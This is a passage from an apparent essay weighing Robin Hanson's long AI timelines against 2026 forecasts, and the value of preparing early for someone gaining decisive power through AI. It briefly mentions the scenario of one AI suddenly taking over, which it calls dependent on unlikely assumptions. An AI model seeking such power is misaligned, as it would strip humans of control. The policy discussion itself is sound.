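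The Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of much slower progress in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, so some members might now give earlier dates. But the assumption rules out later dates than 2100, which makes the answers earlier than they would otherwise be.

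These forecasts measure different things, and any of them could be wrong. METR looked at well-specified tasks, which are a poor guide to whether AI could run a government. People have also predicted many times that human-level AI was imminent, as Hanson often points out. But even the slower panel's date is about 70 years before Hanson's earliest one. He could be right, but it would be reckless to plan on having a century.

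Hanson's view of how lumpy AI progress would be has held up better than his timeline. Since 2019, AI has improved mostly through a long series of models from several competing companies, and no single discovery has put one company far ahead of the rest. But METR's assessment suggests that the steps are coming faster, so gradual progress no longer implies a long wait.

Human-level AI also doesn't have to give anyone decisive power. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hanson wrote that the story of one AI suddenly taking over still depended on several unlikely assumptions. Nothing in the 2026 forecasts refutes that. If ten companies and three governments all have AI that can do a researcher's job, each may become far more powerful without being able to defeat the rest.

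Still, Hanson's own advice now favors starting. In the interview with AI Impacts, he suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system, so that people would know when they were close enough to begin building a field. He also said he didn't object to people preparing for AI like today's if they thought it was likely to reach human level within 20 years. A new academic field can easily take ten or twenty years to become established, so now is about the right time to begin if the slower panel is right, and very late if the AI Futures Project is.

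MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar alarm. They want people to agree in advance on a trigger point, such as the moment when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger would help with decisions governments can make quickly, but it would come too late for a treaty that takes five years to negotiate.

### What an answer costs

The new forecasts don't refute Hanson's other arguments. People will still know more later, and some work done without a concrete design will still be wasted. But "later" may now mean 2030 instead of 2100, so people would gain less by waiting than it seemed in 2019. The designs are also more concrete now. When Hanson gave the interview, people who wanted to discuss how an AI should respond to an attempted coup had to imagine the AI. They can now read Anthropic's constitution for Claude and test whether the model follows it.

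A more complete answer costs more to work out. Working out what humanity should become might take centuries, but Hanson thought a hundred people would probably be enough for general thinking about the dangers of AI. At $200,000 per person per year, ten years of that work would cost $200 million.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that anyone ever gains decisive power, and that the work raises the chance of the holder using it well by one percentage point. The work then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome. That would justify spending $200 million on it if using the power well rather than badly is worth more than $2 trillion, or about 2% of what the world produces in a year. The one percentage point is the weakest guess, because the holder might never read the research. If the true figure is a hundred times smaller, the difference has to be worth $200 trillion, a little under two years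 of world output. It still seems to be worth more than that, because it affects the whole future.

Hanson might accept all this, because money was never his main concern. He called an answer "very expensive" mostly because people would neglect other scenarios. He wanted to divide attention among possible futures roughly in proportion to their probability, with extra for those with extreme consequences. By that rule, AI deserves a much larger share of attention than he gave it in 2019. But the case for studying decisive power in particular may be somewhat weaker, since a world with many competing AI systems is also likely and would need different preparations.

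His worry about false alarms is more serious now. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, many people will remember the forecast as a mistake, and governments may then ignore a better warning about 2035. The AI Futures Project reduces this danger by giving probabilities, but newspapers and politicians tend to remember only the date. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for decisive power would do better to argue that the preparations are cheap and would be useful even if AI developed slowly.

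Thinking in advance also provides a check that later thinking can't, because someone who might gain decisive power can write down, before they have it, what they would do with it and what they would never do. If they want to abandon those rules later, while in power, other people can ask what they have learned since writing them. If they can point only to greater confidence in their own judgement, they should keep to the rules.
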